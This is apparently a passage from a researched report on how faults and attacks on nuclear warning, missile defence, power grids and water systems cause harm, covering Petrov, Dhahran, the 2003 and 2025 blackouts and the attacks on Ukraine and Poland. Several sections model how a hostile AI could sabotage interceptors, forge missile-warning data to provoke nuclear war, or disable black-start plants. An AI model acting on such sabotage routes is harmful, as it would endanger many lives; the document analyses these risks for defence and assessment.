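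Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000) reconstructed a likely cause in *False alarm, nuclear danger*. The satellite was looking across the edge of the Earth towards a missile field in Montana, an angle that Soviet engineers had chosen to reduce stray sunlight. On that date, close to the equinox, the sun, the missile field and the satellite lined up. High clouds over Montana could then have reflected sunlight straight into the infrared sensors, making each cloud look like another launch. The next year, the Soviet Union apparently assigned another satellite to watch the same fields from a different angle, which fits this reconstruction.

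Petrov had little evidence to go on. He reasoned that the United States would start a nuclear war with a massive strike, not with five missiles. He also distrusted the new satellites, and ground radar showed nothing unusual, according to the magazine Physics Today. But radar could not detect missiles until they rose above the horizon, perhaps 15 minutes before impact. Petrov decided less than five minutes after the alarm, according to Peace Magazine's *Colonel Petrov's Good Judgment*.

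The claim that Petrov saved the world is probably an exaggeration. The alert had already gone automatically to the general staff, and several levels of command above Petrov's would have assessed it. The Soviet Union had also built its forces mainly to absorb an attack and then retaliate, so its leaders would probably have waited for actual explosions before launching. But Petrov couldn't be sure of that, and if he had confirmed the alert, his superiors would have lost one of their better reasons to doubt it.

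### The Patriot battery at Dhahran

The US Army designed the Patriot missile system to shoot down aircraft in Europe and to move every few hours to avoid detection. In the 1991 Gulf War it had to stay in one place and defend against Iraqi Scud missiles, which flew more than twice as fast as those aircraft. On 25 February a Scud hit a barracks at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia. GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992) found that the Patriot failed to stop it because of the way the system handled time.

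After the radar first detected a possible Scud, the computer calculated a "range gate", the small region of sky where the missile should appear next. The radar then ignored everything outside that region. If an object appeared inside the gate, the computer confirmed it as a Scud and continued to track it. The calculation depended on the missile's speed and the time, which the system's clock counted in tenths of a second from startup.

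One tenth has no exact form in binary, just as one third has none in decimals. The Patriot's computer stored numbers in 24 bits, which left its version of a tenth too small by about 0.000000095. In 100 hours the clock counted 3,600,000 tenths, so the error grew to

3,600,000 × 0.000000095 ≈ 0.34 seconds

At the speed of a Scud, roughly 2,000 metres a second in GAO's figures, that moved the gate by almost 700 metres.

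| Hours since restart | Clock error (seconds) | Shift of the gate (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

The US Army said that a Patriot battery could not track a Scud once the range gate, the area where its radar looked for the missile, had shifted by half its width. This happened after about 20 hours of continuous running. The battery at Dhahran had been running for more than 100 hours, so its radar looked in the wrong place. The battery did not fire, and the Scud killed 28 Americans.

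Restarting the system would have reset the clock in 60 to 90 seconds. On 11 February the army learned from data that Israeli crews had recorded on their own Patriots that the gate shifted by 20% in eight hours. Nobody did the simple multiplication needed to work out from that figure when the system would stop working. Army officials assumed that other crews did not run their batteries for so long. On 21 February they warned crews about "very long run times" without saying how long that was. They had released corrected software on 16 February, but it reached Dhahran ten days later, the day after the attack. American commanders had chosen not to attach data recorders because they feared they might shut the system down.

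A routine restart would have fixed the fault here, but manual fallback would have been useless. A defence that is easy to repair can still fail if nobody knows it needs repair until the missile lands.

Patriot systems failed in the opposite way in the Iraq war of 2003. On 23 March a battery shot down a British Tornado returning to Kuwait and killed both crew members. Its computer had classified the aircraft as a missile homing in on radar, the aircraft's identification signal had probably failed, and the Patriot crew had about a minute to decide. On 2 April another Patriot killed the pilot of a US Navy F/A-18 after the system identified the jet as a ballistic missile. The Patriot crews had little besides their own display to go on, whereas the officers at SAC in 1980 could compare NORAD's message with data straight from the sensors. The Patriot crews also might have been killed if they had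 waited and the display had been right.

### Software that nobody can test in a real war

In 1983 President Reagan asked scientists for a defence that would make nuclear missiles obsolete. David Parnas, a software engineer with long experience of military aircraft, joined the panel advising on its computers and resigned in June 1985. *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* (Parnas, 1985) argued that nobody could ever have good reason to trust the software.

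Part of the argument applies to all software. A small change in the load on a bridge or the signal into an amplifier produces a small change in the result, so engineers can test a few cases and infer the rest. Software has an enormous number of separate states, and a tiny change in its input can produce completely different behaviour. Programmers therefore make it reliable by using it, finding the errors and correcting them. Parnas recalled that programmers flew by helicopter to navy ships to fix software, and that trucks carrying computers in Vietnam had debugging notes on their walls.

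Nobody could test a shield against a nuclear attack in realistic conditions, and its first real use would be over before anyone could find and fix a mistake. The designers would have to guess which missiles and decoys the enemy would use, and the enemy could change them on the day. The program would also have to keep working while the attack destroyed unpredictable parts of its network.

The rest of the panel replied in the Eastport Study Group report. They conceded that only a war could test the whole system, but pointed out that the same was true of the nuclear missiles the country already relied on. If a missile hits its target in 16 tests out of 20, planners assume that about 80% of such missiles would work, because one missile's failure doesn't usually cause another's. The panel wanted to build the defence from many loosely connected groups that could fight on their own, so that engineers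 could likewise test one group and infer how the whole would perform. Giving up close coordination, which mainly stops two weapons shooting at the same target, would reduce the system's performance by only about 20%.

This is a good answer to the problem of complexity, but it relies on the groups failing independently, and they would probably share software. Suppose two interceptors, each with an 80% chance of success, go after one warhead. If their failures are independent, both miss 4% of the time. If there is also a 5% chance that a shared flaw makes every interceptor miss, both miss 8.8% of the time (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.04). A third interceptor reduces the chance that all miss only to 5.8%, and adding more can't bring it below 5%. This is the same kind of common-mode failure as that of the forty water companies, and a hostile AI would have good reason to look for such a flaw.

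The panel also suggested testing the system by feeding it simulated attacks while it was in service. That would have brought back the danger that NORAD had built its separate test centre to remove.

The argument went on for years. In 1988 Congress's Office of Technology Assessment found a significant probability that the software would fail catastrophically, but the Heritage Foundation's *Meeting the Challenge of SDI Battle Management* rejected that conclusion. The Patriot failure at Dhahran mostly supports Parnas's argument, because real use exposed the error and the army changed the Patriot's software six times during the conflict. But Dhahran also suggests that a defence can become trustworthy with enough real use. Patriots and Israel's Iron Dome have had that since, but a shield against a large nuclear attack can't get it.

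### Golden Dome and AI

In January 2025 President Trump revived the idea of a national missile shield when he ordered a defence for the whole United States, now known as Golden Dome, which is meant to include interceptors in orbit. These interceptors would have to launch within a few minutes at most to hit a missile while its motor is burning, so software would have to do nearly everything, perhaps including deciding to fire.

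An attacker could also defeat a large fleet of orbital interceptors by sabotaging a small part of it. The Eastport Study Group calculated that a weapon platform with a range of 2,000 kilometres covers about 2.5% of the Earth's surface. If an enemy launches all its missiles from one place, only about 2.5% of the platforms can reach them in time. In a fleet of 1,000 that is 25 platforms, and a hostile AI that disabled those 25 for five minutes would defeat that layer of the defence.

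Outsiders can't easily judge whether an AI could get that far, because the relevant networks are secret, but the public audits are not reassuring. In 2018 the Pentagon's inspector general visited five sites that held technical information on ballistic missile defence and found basic lapses, such as unencrypted portable drives and known software flaws that staff had not fixed. The audit is evidence of careless habits, but it doesn't show that anyone could reach an interceptor, because those networks did not control weapons.

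Parnas expected little help from AI. In 1985 the term often meant a set of rules copied from human experts, and Parnas trusted such programs even less than ordinary ones because nobody could tell when they would fail. Modern AI learns from examples and is far more capable, but its failures are still hard to predict, especially in situations unlike its training. Parnas also dismissed mathematical proofs of correctness, partly because they worked only for programs of under 500 lines. Proofs can now handle longer programs, but Parnas's other objection still holds. A proof shows only that a program meets its specification, and nobody can write a complete specification for decoys they have never seen.

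In *Military Artificial Intelligence as a Contributor to Global Catastrophic Risk* (2023), Maas, Lucero-Matteucci and Cooke list early warning and missile defence among the uses that armed forces commonly propose for AI. They think autonomous weapons are unlikely to kill a million people in the near term, because of the cost of making enough, and they worry much more about AI in or around nuclear forces. The 2022 US Nuclear Posture Review committed the country to keeping a human "in the loop" for actions critical to a president's nuclear decisions, and in November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that people should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. However, a person in the loop of a warning system sees mostly what the software displays.

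### What a hostile AI could cause

If a hostile AI did gain access to these systems, disabling a defence would do no harm until somebody launched a missile, as Iraq did at Dhahran, and the AI might have no influence over that. Between nuclear powers, the main protection is the threat of retaliation, which remains whether or not the interceptors work. Disabling a warning system during a crisis may be more dangerous, because its owners could mistake the blackout for the start of an attack. The AI might be able to do that without access to the warning computers, by cutting their power. In 1985, according to GAO, NORAD's command centre was still waiting for a power supply that could keep its computers running through an interruption.

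An AI that made a missile defence system fire at the wrong target could immediately kill anywhere from two people, as in the Tornado, to a few hundred in an airliner. Such an incident would lead to a nuclear exchange only if leaders chose to escalate, and they would usually have days to find out what had happened. The Soviet Union made 1983 more dangerous when it shot down the South Korean airliner, but no war followed. If two nuclear powers were already fighting, their leaders would have less time and be less willing to believe that the incident was an accident.

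A false alarm is the most direct route to nuclear war, because it puts pressure on leaders to act within minutes. People have a good record of recognising false alarms, but all the Cold War examples were accidents. The faulty chip in 1980 produced random numbers that differed between command posts, and the clouds over Montana in 1983 looked like too few missiles to be a believable attack. Someone deliberately faking an attack would avoid such errors. Requiring two independent sensors to agree makes accidental false alarms rare. If each gives a false reading in one hour out of a thousand, both will do so in the same hour only once in a million hours. But an AI that controls the software combining their data could falsify both readings at once.

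The number of separate paths from the sensors to the people therefore matters. In the system Hart and Goldwater described, the satellites and the newest submarine-warning radars sent data directly to all four command posts as well as through NORAD. The radars that watched for long-range missiles reported only to NORAD. An intruder at NORAD could have forged the radar evidence of a long-range attack, but SAC and the Pentagon could still have compared it with data received directly from the satellites.

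A hostile AI could also use false alarms to hide a real attack. Hart and Goldwater noticed an "air of confusion" in the command posts after officers had recognised the 1980 data as wrong, and asked whether the same officers could have handled a real attack at that moment. One side's precautions can also alarm the other. After the 1979 incident the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, wrote to Carter that the error was "fraught with a tremendous danger". When journalists asked whether Soviet officers might respond to an American alert and set off a chain reaction, an American defence official could only hope that Soviet safeguards were as good as American ones.

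The last safeguard is that people have to give the order, and its strength depends on how long they are willing to wait. In the late 1970s the United States made plans to launch its missiles while an attack was still on its way. The nuclear analyst Bruce Blair thought this weakened the older safeguard of confirming that an attack was really happening. The Soviet Union took a different approach in the 1980s with Perimeter, a system that could pass launch orders to its missiles if nuclear weapons had exploded and nobody could reach the leadership. A forged radar track would not have met those conditions, but the only people left to question a mistake were a few officers in a bunker.

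A false alarm is much less dangerous if leaders are prepared to wait for an explosion before retaliating, because an AI can fake a launch on a screen far more easily than it can fake a destroyed city. But if they wait, a real attack might destroy land-based missiles and command posts before anyone could use them. American presidents have kept the option of launching before an attack lands, and documents published by the National Security Archive show that the Reagan administration valued this option partly because it kept Moscow uncertain.

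## How do computer faults and attacks lead to blackouts?

Missile warning officers have a few minutes to question what their computers report. Grid operators sometimes have an hour, but sometimes they have no time at all because automatic switches disconnect lines and generators in a fraction of a second. These switches protect equipment from damage, but they can also spread a small fault across several states or countries. Accidental blackouts in North America in 2003 and in Spain and Portugal in 2025 each cut power to about 50 million people. Deliberate attacks on grid computers have so far caused much smaller outages.

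### Why supply must match demand every second

Grids can store only a little of the electricity they carry, so generators have to produce most of it at the moment people use it. The large generators on a connected grid turn in step, producing current that alternates 60 times a second (60 hertz) in North America and 50 times in Europe. If customers draw more power than fuel, steam or water supplies to the generators, the difference comes from the generators' spinning energy, so they slow down.

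Suppose a European grid loses a power station supplying 5% of its electricity, and its spinning machines hold enough energy to run the whole grid for five seconds. The shortfall uses up 1% of that energy every second. The machines' energy depends on the square of their speed, so they slow by about 0.5% a second, and the grid's frequency falls with them by about 0.25 hertz a second. After four seconds the frequency has fallen from 50 hertz to 49, at which point European grids start to cut off blocks of customers automatically. Normally, other generators raise their output in time to prevent this. If they can't, the frequency may fall far enough to damage turbine blades. Generators then disconnect to protect themselves, which worsens the shortage.

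A grid can also fail when it has enough power but too few lines to carry it. Electricity divides among all the available paths, so operators can't send it down a chosen line. They mostly influence its flow by changing which power stations run. A line that carries too much power heats up, stretches and sags towards the ground. Protective relays measure the current and voltage on a line and open its circuit breakers if they detect a fault, which engineers call "tripping" the line.

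Three identical lines might supply a city with 240 megawatts (MW), each carrying 80 MW with a limit of 100 MW. If a branch falls on one line and trips it, the city still draws 240 MW, so the other two lines must carry 120 MW each. Both exceed their limits and trip, and the whole city loses power although two of its three lines had nothing wrong with them.

If each line had carried 60 MW, the loss of one would have left the others with 90 MW each, and the lights would have stayed on. A set of n identical lines can survive the loss of one if

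total load ≤ (n − 1) × limit of one line

which is 200 MW here. This is a simple case of the N-1 rule, under which operators must run a grid so that it can survive the loss of its most important line or generator. The two surviving lines at 90 MW each would not meet the rule, because the loss of either would put 180 MW on the last one. The operators would have to reduce the load to 100 MW by starting a power station inside the city or by cutting off customers. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004) gives the time limit for such adjustments in North America as 30 minutes.

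Half an hour is usually enough when failures are random. If a line fails once a year on average, the chance that it fails in a particular half-hour is about 1 in 17,500. An attacker who can disconnect several lines at once doesn't have to rely on chance. Some grids can withstand two simultaneous losses in certain areas, such as around a big city, but no grid can afford to prepare for every combination of losses.

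Relays can also disconnect lines that have no fault. A short circuit makes the voltage on a line fall and the current surge, so many relays detect faults by dividing the voltage by the current. If the voltage on a heavily loaded line drops by 10% while the current doubles, this ratio falls to 45% of its normal value, which can look like a distant short circuit. Some relays have a slower backup setting, known as zone 3, that covers faults well beyond the far end of their own line. In 2003, relays with this setting disconnected key lines that were only overloaded, which made the blackout spread faster and further.

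Relays disconnect equipment before it burns out, so crews can usually switch it back on instead of replacing it. The grid would therefore not be safer without them. An attacker who disabled the relays might cause a smaller blackout at first but much more lasting damage.

### Silent alarms in Ohio, August 2003

Shortly after 14:14 on 14 August 2003, alarm software at FirstEnergy, a power company in northern Ohio, stalled while processing an alarm. The software was meant to alert operators when an important piece of equipment changed state or passed a limit. Nobody had set it up to give a warning if it failed, and the operators did not know it had stopped working.

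Unprocessed data accumulated, and at 14:41 the server that ran the software failed. A backup server took over, but the program was still stalled when it moved across, and the backup failed 13 minutes later. The operators' screens normally refreshed every one to three seconds, but at times they now took as long as 59 seconds. Paper charts on the control room wall kept scrolling while their pens drew a flat line at the last valid reading, and there is no sign that anybody noticed.

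FirstEnergy's computer staff received automatic messages about the servers. They had restarted the main one by 15:08 and thought they had solved the problem, but they didn't ask the control room whether the alarms were working. At 15:42 an operator told them the alarms were still down. The two groups considered a complete restart but decided against it, because the grid was by then precarious and a restart would have left the operators with even less information for a while.

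The rest of the control system kept collecting accurate measurements, which operators could have checked by hand on their screens if they had known about the fault. Instead, they took the absence of alarms to mean that the grid was healthy. When the neighbouring company, American Electric Power, called at 14:32 to report that a line between the two systems had tripped and reconnected, the FirstEnergy operator dismissed the report because nothing on FirstEnergy's own system confirmed it.

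Three major lines then failed after touching trees that FirstEnergy had allowed to grow too tall. The first tripped at 15:05 while carrying only 44% of its rated limit, the second at 15:32 at 88%, and the third at 15:41 at 93%. Each loss pushed more power onto the remaining lines, and smaller lines began to fail as well. At 16:05:57 a zone 3 relay tripped another major line, which cut the last high-voltage path from the south-east into northern Ohio.

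According to the Task Force, that was the last moment when anyone could have prevented the cascade. By 16:13, more than 508 generating units at 265 power plants had shut down, and about 50 million people in eight American states and Ontario had lost power. Some parts of the United States did not get power back for four days, and parts of Ontario had rolling blackouts for more than a week.

The investigators named four groups of causes, and the software failure was part of only one, FirstEnergy's poor awareness of its own grid. They also blamed the company for neglecting the trees and for never properly studying how easily voltage could collapse around Cleveland and Akron. The fourth group was inadequate help from regional organisations. The Midwest Independent System Operator, which oversaw FirstEnergy's part of the grid, was having trouble with its own monitoring software and could not fully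 identify the danger until 16:04.

Because the software stalled, operators lost most of the hour between the first major line failure and the start of the cascade, when they could have cut off some customers in northern Ohio to keep power on for the rest. The stall itself did not disconnect any lines. As with false missile alarms, the damage from losing the alarms would depend heavily on timing. An attacker who silenced them when the trees were trimmed and the lines lightly loaded might have achieved nothing.

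The cascade also stopped without human intervention, after affecting about a tenth of the load on the grid that covers eastern North America. The surges weakened with distance, and denser networks of high-voltage lines absorbed them. Some areas separated from the failing grid with enough generation to supply themselves, and most of New England kept its power. Québec was largely unaffected because almost all its links to its neighbours use direct current, through which disturbances spread less easily.

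### Too much voltage in Spain, April 2025

The Iberian blackout of 28 April 2025 left operators far less time. At 12:32 the grid still seemed to be under control, and less than 90 seconds later mainland Spain and Portugal had lost power. ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), the official investigation by European grid operators and regulators, calls it the first European blackout in which the immediate problem was too much voltage.

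Voltage is often compared to the pressure in a water pipe. Operators control it largely through reactive power, the energy that supplies the electric and magnetic fields around equipment and does no useful work for customers. Equipment raises the voltage when it produces reactive power and lowers the voltage when it absorbs it. Lightly loaded power lines produce reactive power, so their voltage tends to rise.

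Spain's main lines nominally run at 400 kilovolts (kV). Most of Europe keeps such lines between 380 and 420 kV, but Spanish rules sometimes allowed up to 435 kV. Some Spanish generators only had to stay connected up to 435 kV, so they could be about to disconnect even though the grid's voltage was still within the permitted limit.

Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*, an account of the panel's report, describes how the voltage got out of control. In the half-hour before the collapse, the power flows on the grid twice began to swing back and forth. Spanish and French operators calmed the swings by reducing exports and reconnecting lines, which also raised the voltage. Soon after 12:32, large wind and solar plants cut their output by about 500 MW. These plants absorbed reactive power in fixed proportion to the electricity they produced, so they absorbed less just as the voltage was rising.

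At 12:32:57 a transformer near Granada tripped, disconnecting 355 MW of generation. Over the next 21 seconds Spain lost another 727 MW around Badajoz and 928 MW in several other regions. Every generator that disconnected stopped absorbing reactive power, so the voltage rose further and disconnected more generators. The failure spread as in the three-line example, but through rising voltage instead of overloaded lines. By 12:33:24 Spain had lost its last link to France.

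Automatic systems in Spain and Portugal cut off customers as designed, but their main purpose was to handle a shortage of power. They could not stop a collapse driven by excess voltage, and cutting off customers can even raise the voltage because the lines then carry less power. The panel also found in simulations that more heavy spinning machinery, which slows changes in frequency, would not have kept the two countries' grids synchronised with the rest of Europe.

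More automation might have helped. Spain has shunt reactors, large coils that absorb reactive power, but about 42% of their capacity was disconnected at 12:32. Operators had switched some off minutes earlier, when the voltage was low, and had no time to choose which to reconnect and do it by hand. The panel recommended automatic switching. This case does not fit Geer's view that manual methods make a system safer, because the manual step was too slow to help.

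Some generators also disconnected before the voltage reached the level at which the rules allowed it. Rooftop solar panels disconnected too, and grid operators could neither monitor nor control most of them. Each panel was tiny, but many stopped together because their similar automatic protection reacted to the same high voltage, a common-mode failure within the wider cascade.

The Spanish government's investigation ruled out a cyberattack, according to Industrial News' *Iberia blackout caused by ‘overvoltage’ and ‘chain reaction’ says Spain*, and ENTSO-E's panel explained the Iberian blackout without one. An attacker who controlled enough wind and solar plants might in principle start a similar chain of disconnections without touching the grid operator's computers. The number of plants needed would depend on the state of the grid that day.

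### The attacks on Ukraine

On 23 December 2015, attackers cut off power in Ukraine by opening circuit breakers remotely. They had obtained valid passwords, according to *Cyber-Attack Against Ukrainian Critical Infrastructure* (2016), an alert from ICS-CERT, the US government's team for industrial control systems. More than 225,000 customers lost power. Each customer is a connection such as a household or business, so the number of people was higher.

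The attackers hit three regional distribution companies, which deliver electricity from the main grid to homes and businesses. Some substations at one company were disconnected for three hours, according to E-ISAC, an information-sharing centre for the North American power industry, and SANS, a security training organisation. Hunton's *NERC Report Highlights Lessons Learned from Ukraine Electric Utility Cyber Attack*, a law firm's summary of an American study, reports that the attackers had begun studying their targets about six months earlier and struck them within 30 minutes of one another.

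Power returned within hours because the companies could work without their damaged control systems, by sending crews to the substations to close the breakers by hand. The control systems took much longer to recover, and operators remained constrained long after power returned. In the meantime, manual operation provided almost all of the normal service.

A second attack, on 17 December 2016, disconnected a transmission substation near Kyiv. It cut off about a fifth of the capital's night-time electricity use for a little over an hour, until staff restored the supply manually. E-ISAC and SANS's *ICS Defense Use Case No. 6* (2017) examined the malicious software that the attackers reportedly used. Although the second attack had smaller effects than the first, it was more worrying technically because this software could send commands to the breakers itself, whereas in 2015 people had operated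 them remotely, one after another.

Both attacks were far smaller than the Iberian accident. If each of the 225,000 Ukrainian connections served three people and the power was off for six hours, the 2015 attack caused about 4 million person-hours of outage. If 50 million people in Spain and Portugal lost power for an average of eight hours, the accident caused 400 million, about a hundred times as much.

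The 2015 attack in Ukraine didn't cause a wider cascade partly because the attackers struck distribution companies. Opening a distribution company's breakers cuts off its customers, but it also reduces demand on the main grid, so it doesn't overload neighbouring lines the way losing a major transmission line can. The 2016 attackers targeted the transmission grid and still didn't cause a wider cascade. Two attacks are too few to show that a cascade is hard to cause deliberately, but they do show that controlling some breakers doesn't guarantee one.

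### Poland, December 2025

On 29 December 2025, ten years after the first cyberattack on Ukraine's power grid, attackers tried to damage several parts of Poland's energy system during cold, snowy weather. The targets included at least 30 wind and solar farms and a combined heat and power plant that supplied heat to nearly half a million customers. The *Energy Sector Incident Report* by CERT Polska, Poland's national computer emergency team, compares the attacks to arson because their only purpose was destruction.

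The wind and solar farms lost contact with the companies that monitored them but went on generating electricity. The attackers had enough access to threaten generation too. CERT Polska found that the Polish grid would have remained stable under that day's conditions even if all 30 sites had stopped generating. At the large heat and power plant, security software detected and blocked a program designed to erase the plant's data.

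Eight months later, CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Report of the December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* (2026) disclosed another target, a smaller plant that heated the homes of 50,000 people. The attack shut down a steam turbine and the plant's water treatment equipment. The operators reacted quickly, the outage was short, and nobody lost heating.

The attack did limited harm mainly because the grid had spare generation and most of the damaged equipment controlled communications, not the flow of power. The mild results therefore don't show that Poland's defences were strong. The attackers reached dozens of sites partly because many of them used the same equipment and had similar weaknesses, which are the conditions for a common-mode failure. They got into the smaller plant through a private mobile-data network with a configuration error that CERT Polska found to be common in Poland and believes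 to be widespread abroad.

Investigators disagree about who was responsible. CERT Polska attributed the attacks to a group linked to Russia's Federal Security Service (FSB), while the security companies ESET and Dragos named a different group with moderate confidence, as The Hacker News (2026) reported. The damage is much better established than the attackers' identity because investigators could examine the broken equipment.

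### How solid are the reports about Britain?

In August 2026 news organisations reported that hackers linked to Iran had shut down a small British power plant for four days in July. The shutdown is plausible, but the Iranian connection is a suspicion. Much of the coverage goes back to one newspaper, The Telegraph (Stan, 2026, *Iran-linked hackers shut down a UK power plant for four days*), so the repeated reports do not independently confirm the claim. CBS News' *Iran-linked hackers blamed for taking down U.K. power plant for first time* (2026) also attributes it to "reports".

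Tahir (2026), in *UK energy alert issued after Iranian cyber attack on power plant*, calls the attack Iranian in the headline but reports only that hackers linked to Iran's Revolutionary Guards are suspected. The plant is small and unnamed, according to Tracey (2026), in *Iran-backed hackers shut down UK power plant for four days*, so outsiders can't easily check the account with its owner.

Ynet's *Iranian hackers shut UK power plant for four days in unprecedented cyberattack* (2026) reports that officials said the breach had not threatened the wider British grid, which makes it fairly likely that some such attack happened. But a small plant can be offline for four days without causing a blackout, because other power stations can usually make up for it. Even if every detail is true, the case is therefore weak evidence about what an attack could do to the public.

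### Restarting a dead grid

Most power stations need electricity to start, because it drives their pumps, fans and control systems. They normally take it from the grid. If the whole grid has lost power, operators have to carry out a black start, which begins with generators that can start without outside power. These are often hydroelectric plants, which need little more than water and enough stored energy to open the gates.

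Suppose one such plant can produce 50 MW. Operators use it to energise a line to a larger gas-fired station, whose pumps and fans need 10 MW. They also connect a few neighbourhoods, because generators and lines are hard to keep stable when demand is too low. Once the gas-fired station is running, it can help start others, and operators gradually join these small "islands" of power into a full grid.

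The early steps are delicate because the islands are small. Connecting a neighbourhood that uses 5 MW would make no visible difference to a national grid, but on an island running at 50 MW it creates a 10% shortfall, twice the shortfall in the earlier example. If the generator did not respond, the frequency could fall from 50 hertz to 49 in about two seconds. A mistake can shut down the island and force the operators to start again.

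After the 2025 blackout in Spain and Portugal, attempts to restart parts of Spain's grid from local plants failed in Galicia, Andalucía and several other regions, and operators had to bring in power from neighbouring areas. According to Power Magazine, some black-start units were difficult to start, and solar panels that operators could not control made the restarted sections unstable. Voice communications failed at local grid companies and power stations, but those of the national grid operators kept working. Portugal's grid was fully back by 00:22 the next morning and Spain's transmission grid by about 04:00.

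Electricity from France and Morocco made it much easier to restart Spain's grid. If the French grid had collapsed as well, Spain would have had to rely on local plants, several of which had failed. Nobody has ever had to restart a grid the size of continental Europe's without power from a neighbouring grid. Engineers have plans and models for it, but the work might take days or much longer.

Black-start plants are also an attractive target for a hostile AI, because operators might not notice damage until they needed the plants. Likewise, the fault in the Patriot battery at Dhahran did no harm until a missile arrived. Regular tests would reveal some of this damage, and ENTSO-E's panel recommended realistic tests at least every three years.

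### Why transformers matter so much

The outages in Ohio, Spain and Ukraine lasted hours or days partly because most of the heavy machinery survived. A grid with destroyed transformers would be much harder to repair. Transformers raise the voltage of electricity so that it can travel long distances efficiently, then lower it again for customers. Few factories can make the largest ones, and they usually build each to order for a particular site. By the mid-2020s, buyers commonly waited two years or more. These transformers weigh hundreds of tonnes, so moving one may require a special railway wagon and weeks of planning. Utilities keep some spares, but a spare that fits one substation may not fit another.

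The formula for the invented town's water supply shows what this could mean for electricity. Take a city of 1,000,000 people with no reserve of power. If the supply fails completely for two days, the city loses 2 million person-days of electricity. Now suppose an attacker destroys several transformers and the survivors can supply only a third of normal demand for a year. The loss is

1,000,000 × (1 − 1/3) × 365 ≈ 243 million person-days

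or more than 120 times as much. The city would not be dark all year. Its operators would ration the supply, perhaps giving each district eight hours of power a day, and would try to keep hospitals and water pumps running throughout. Emergency generators, borrowed transformers and people moving away would reduce the loss further.

It is less clear that an attacker could destroy transformers through computers. Computer commands can damage some grid machinery. In a 2007 test known as Aurora, engineers at Idaho National Laboratory used them to wreck a large diesel generator, and the Stuxnet malware wrecked Iranian centrifuges. But no publicly known cyberattack has destroyed a large grid transformer. Many transformers have mechanical protective devices that react to gas or pressure inside the tank and do not depend on software. An attacker would have to defeat several kinds of protection, at many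 sites, before operators noticed and disconnected the equipment.

Physical damage, by contrast, has caused long outages several times. In 1998 central Auckland, in New Zealand, lost most of its power for about five weeks after its four main supply cables failed one after another. Hurricane Maria destroyed much of Puerto Rico's grid in 2017, and the last customers waited almost a year for power. Since 2022 Russian missiles and drones have repeatedly destroyed Ukrainian transformers and power stations. This has led to long periods of rationing, but total blackouts have usually been much shorter because engineers rerouted power, used spares and received equipment from abroad.

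No computer attack has left a whole country or continent without normal power for months, except in models. An analysis by the US Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, reported by the Wall Street Journal in 2014, found that losing a small number of critical substations on a hot day could black out most of the country for weeks or months. The analysis is good evidence that the American grid depends heavily on a few sites. However, it assumed that the substations were already out of action, so it doesn't show whether a hostile AI could disable them through their computers or how long they would stay disabled.

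## How much harm can be done through water control systems?

The Spanish and Portuguese grids collapsed in under 90 seconds, partly because a grid stores very little of what it delivers. Most water systems keep hours or days of supply in towers and tanks, so taps keep running for a while after the pumps stop. That delay is largely why no cyberattack on a water system is known to have killed anyone. The worst water failures of recent decades had other causes, but they are a better guide than past cyberattacks to what a successful attacker might do.

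### What the computers control

A typical waterworks draws water from a river or well, filters it, adds chlorine to kill germs and pumps it into towers, whose height keeps the pipes under pressure. Controllers run the pumps and valves and set the dose of each chemical. They also run the lift stations that pump sewage uphill where it can't flow by gravity, and the blowers at sewage works that supply air to the bacteria that break the sewage down.

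Physical limits would constrain an intruder who tried to poison a town with its own treatment chemicals. A chemical pump has a top speed and draws from a tank of fixed size. If the pump can deliver at most four times the normal dose, raising the set point a hundredfold won't exceed that. The overdosed water then mixes with what is already in the towers. If the towers hold a day's supply and somebody stops the overdose after two hours, the overdosed water makes up about a twelfth of the mixture, which ends up at 1.25 times the normal dose. Houses on pipes that branch off before the towers might get the overdosed water undiluted.

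Many plants have instruments that sound an alarm if the chlorine or acidity is wrong. These help only if their readings don't pass through the controller that the intruder has altered. Laboratory tests don't depend on the controls, but they are so slow that people have drunk the water by the time the results arrive. After a water tower malfunction affected three Minneapolis suburbs in July 2025, samples needed 16 to 18 hours to incubate, according to The Minnesota Star Tribune's *‘Perfect storm’ led to Twin Cities suburban boil water advisory*.

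Staff can also close valves and start pumps by hand. McLaughlin (2026), in *Are hacks of U.S. water facilities a new front in the Iran war?*, reports that experienced operators think remote poisoning would be difficult. One was more worried that an intruder might make the pressure swing up and down and burst a pipe, which would take longer to repair than a changed setting.

### What earlier intruders achieved

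| Incident | Access | Physical effect | People harmed | Time to recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maroochy, Australia, 2000 | Former contractor with a radio and control software | About 800,000 litres of raw sewage spilled | None reported | Faults continued for about three months, until the arrest |
| Oldsmar, Florida, 2021 | Disputed: an intruder or an employee's mistake | Chemical set point changed, water unaffected | None | Minutes |
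| Aliquippa, Pennsylvania, 2023 | Controller on the internet with a default password | Automatic control lost at one pumping station | None | Staff switched to manual control the same day |
| Muleshoe, Texas, 2024 | Remote login to control software | Water tower overflowed | None | Under an hour |
| Bremanger, Norway, 2025 | Valve controls on the internet, probably with a weak password | Dam valve fully open | None | About four hours |

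The Maroochy attacker did the most damage, releasing sewage that killed fish, turned a creek black and reached parks and the grounds of a hotel. The attacker had worked for the company that installed the council's control system, and had then failed to get a job with the council. He or she knew how the 142 pumping stations worked and sent them false commands on at least 46 occasions. The attack lasted so long mainly because it looked like faulty equipment. Engineers spent weeks looking for faults in the fairly new system, until one of them worked out from the radio traffic that somebody was interfering.

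The most famous case, at Oldsmar, Florida, is also the weakest evidence that an attacker could do harm through water controls. In February 2021 an operator saw the target level of sodium hydroxide, which controls the water's acidity, jump from 100 to 11,100 parts per million. The operator changed it back at once, and the local sheriff announced an attempted poisoning. Two years later the former city manager said that an employee had probably done it by accident, and the FBI said it could not confirm a break-in. Even on the sheriff's account, the water would have taken at least a day to reach homes, and sensors would probably have caught the change first. *The Cyberattacks on the U.S Water Sector and the Iran Question*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, lists a more likely attempt in April 2020, when attackers tried to raise the chlorine level in Israeli drinking water, also with no reported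 harm.

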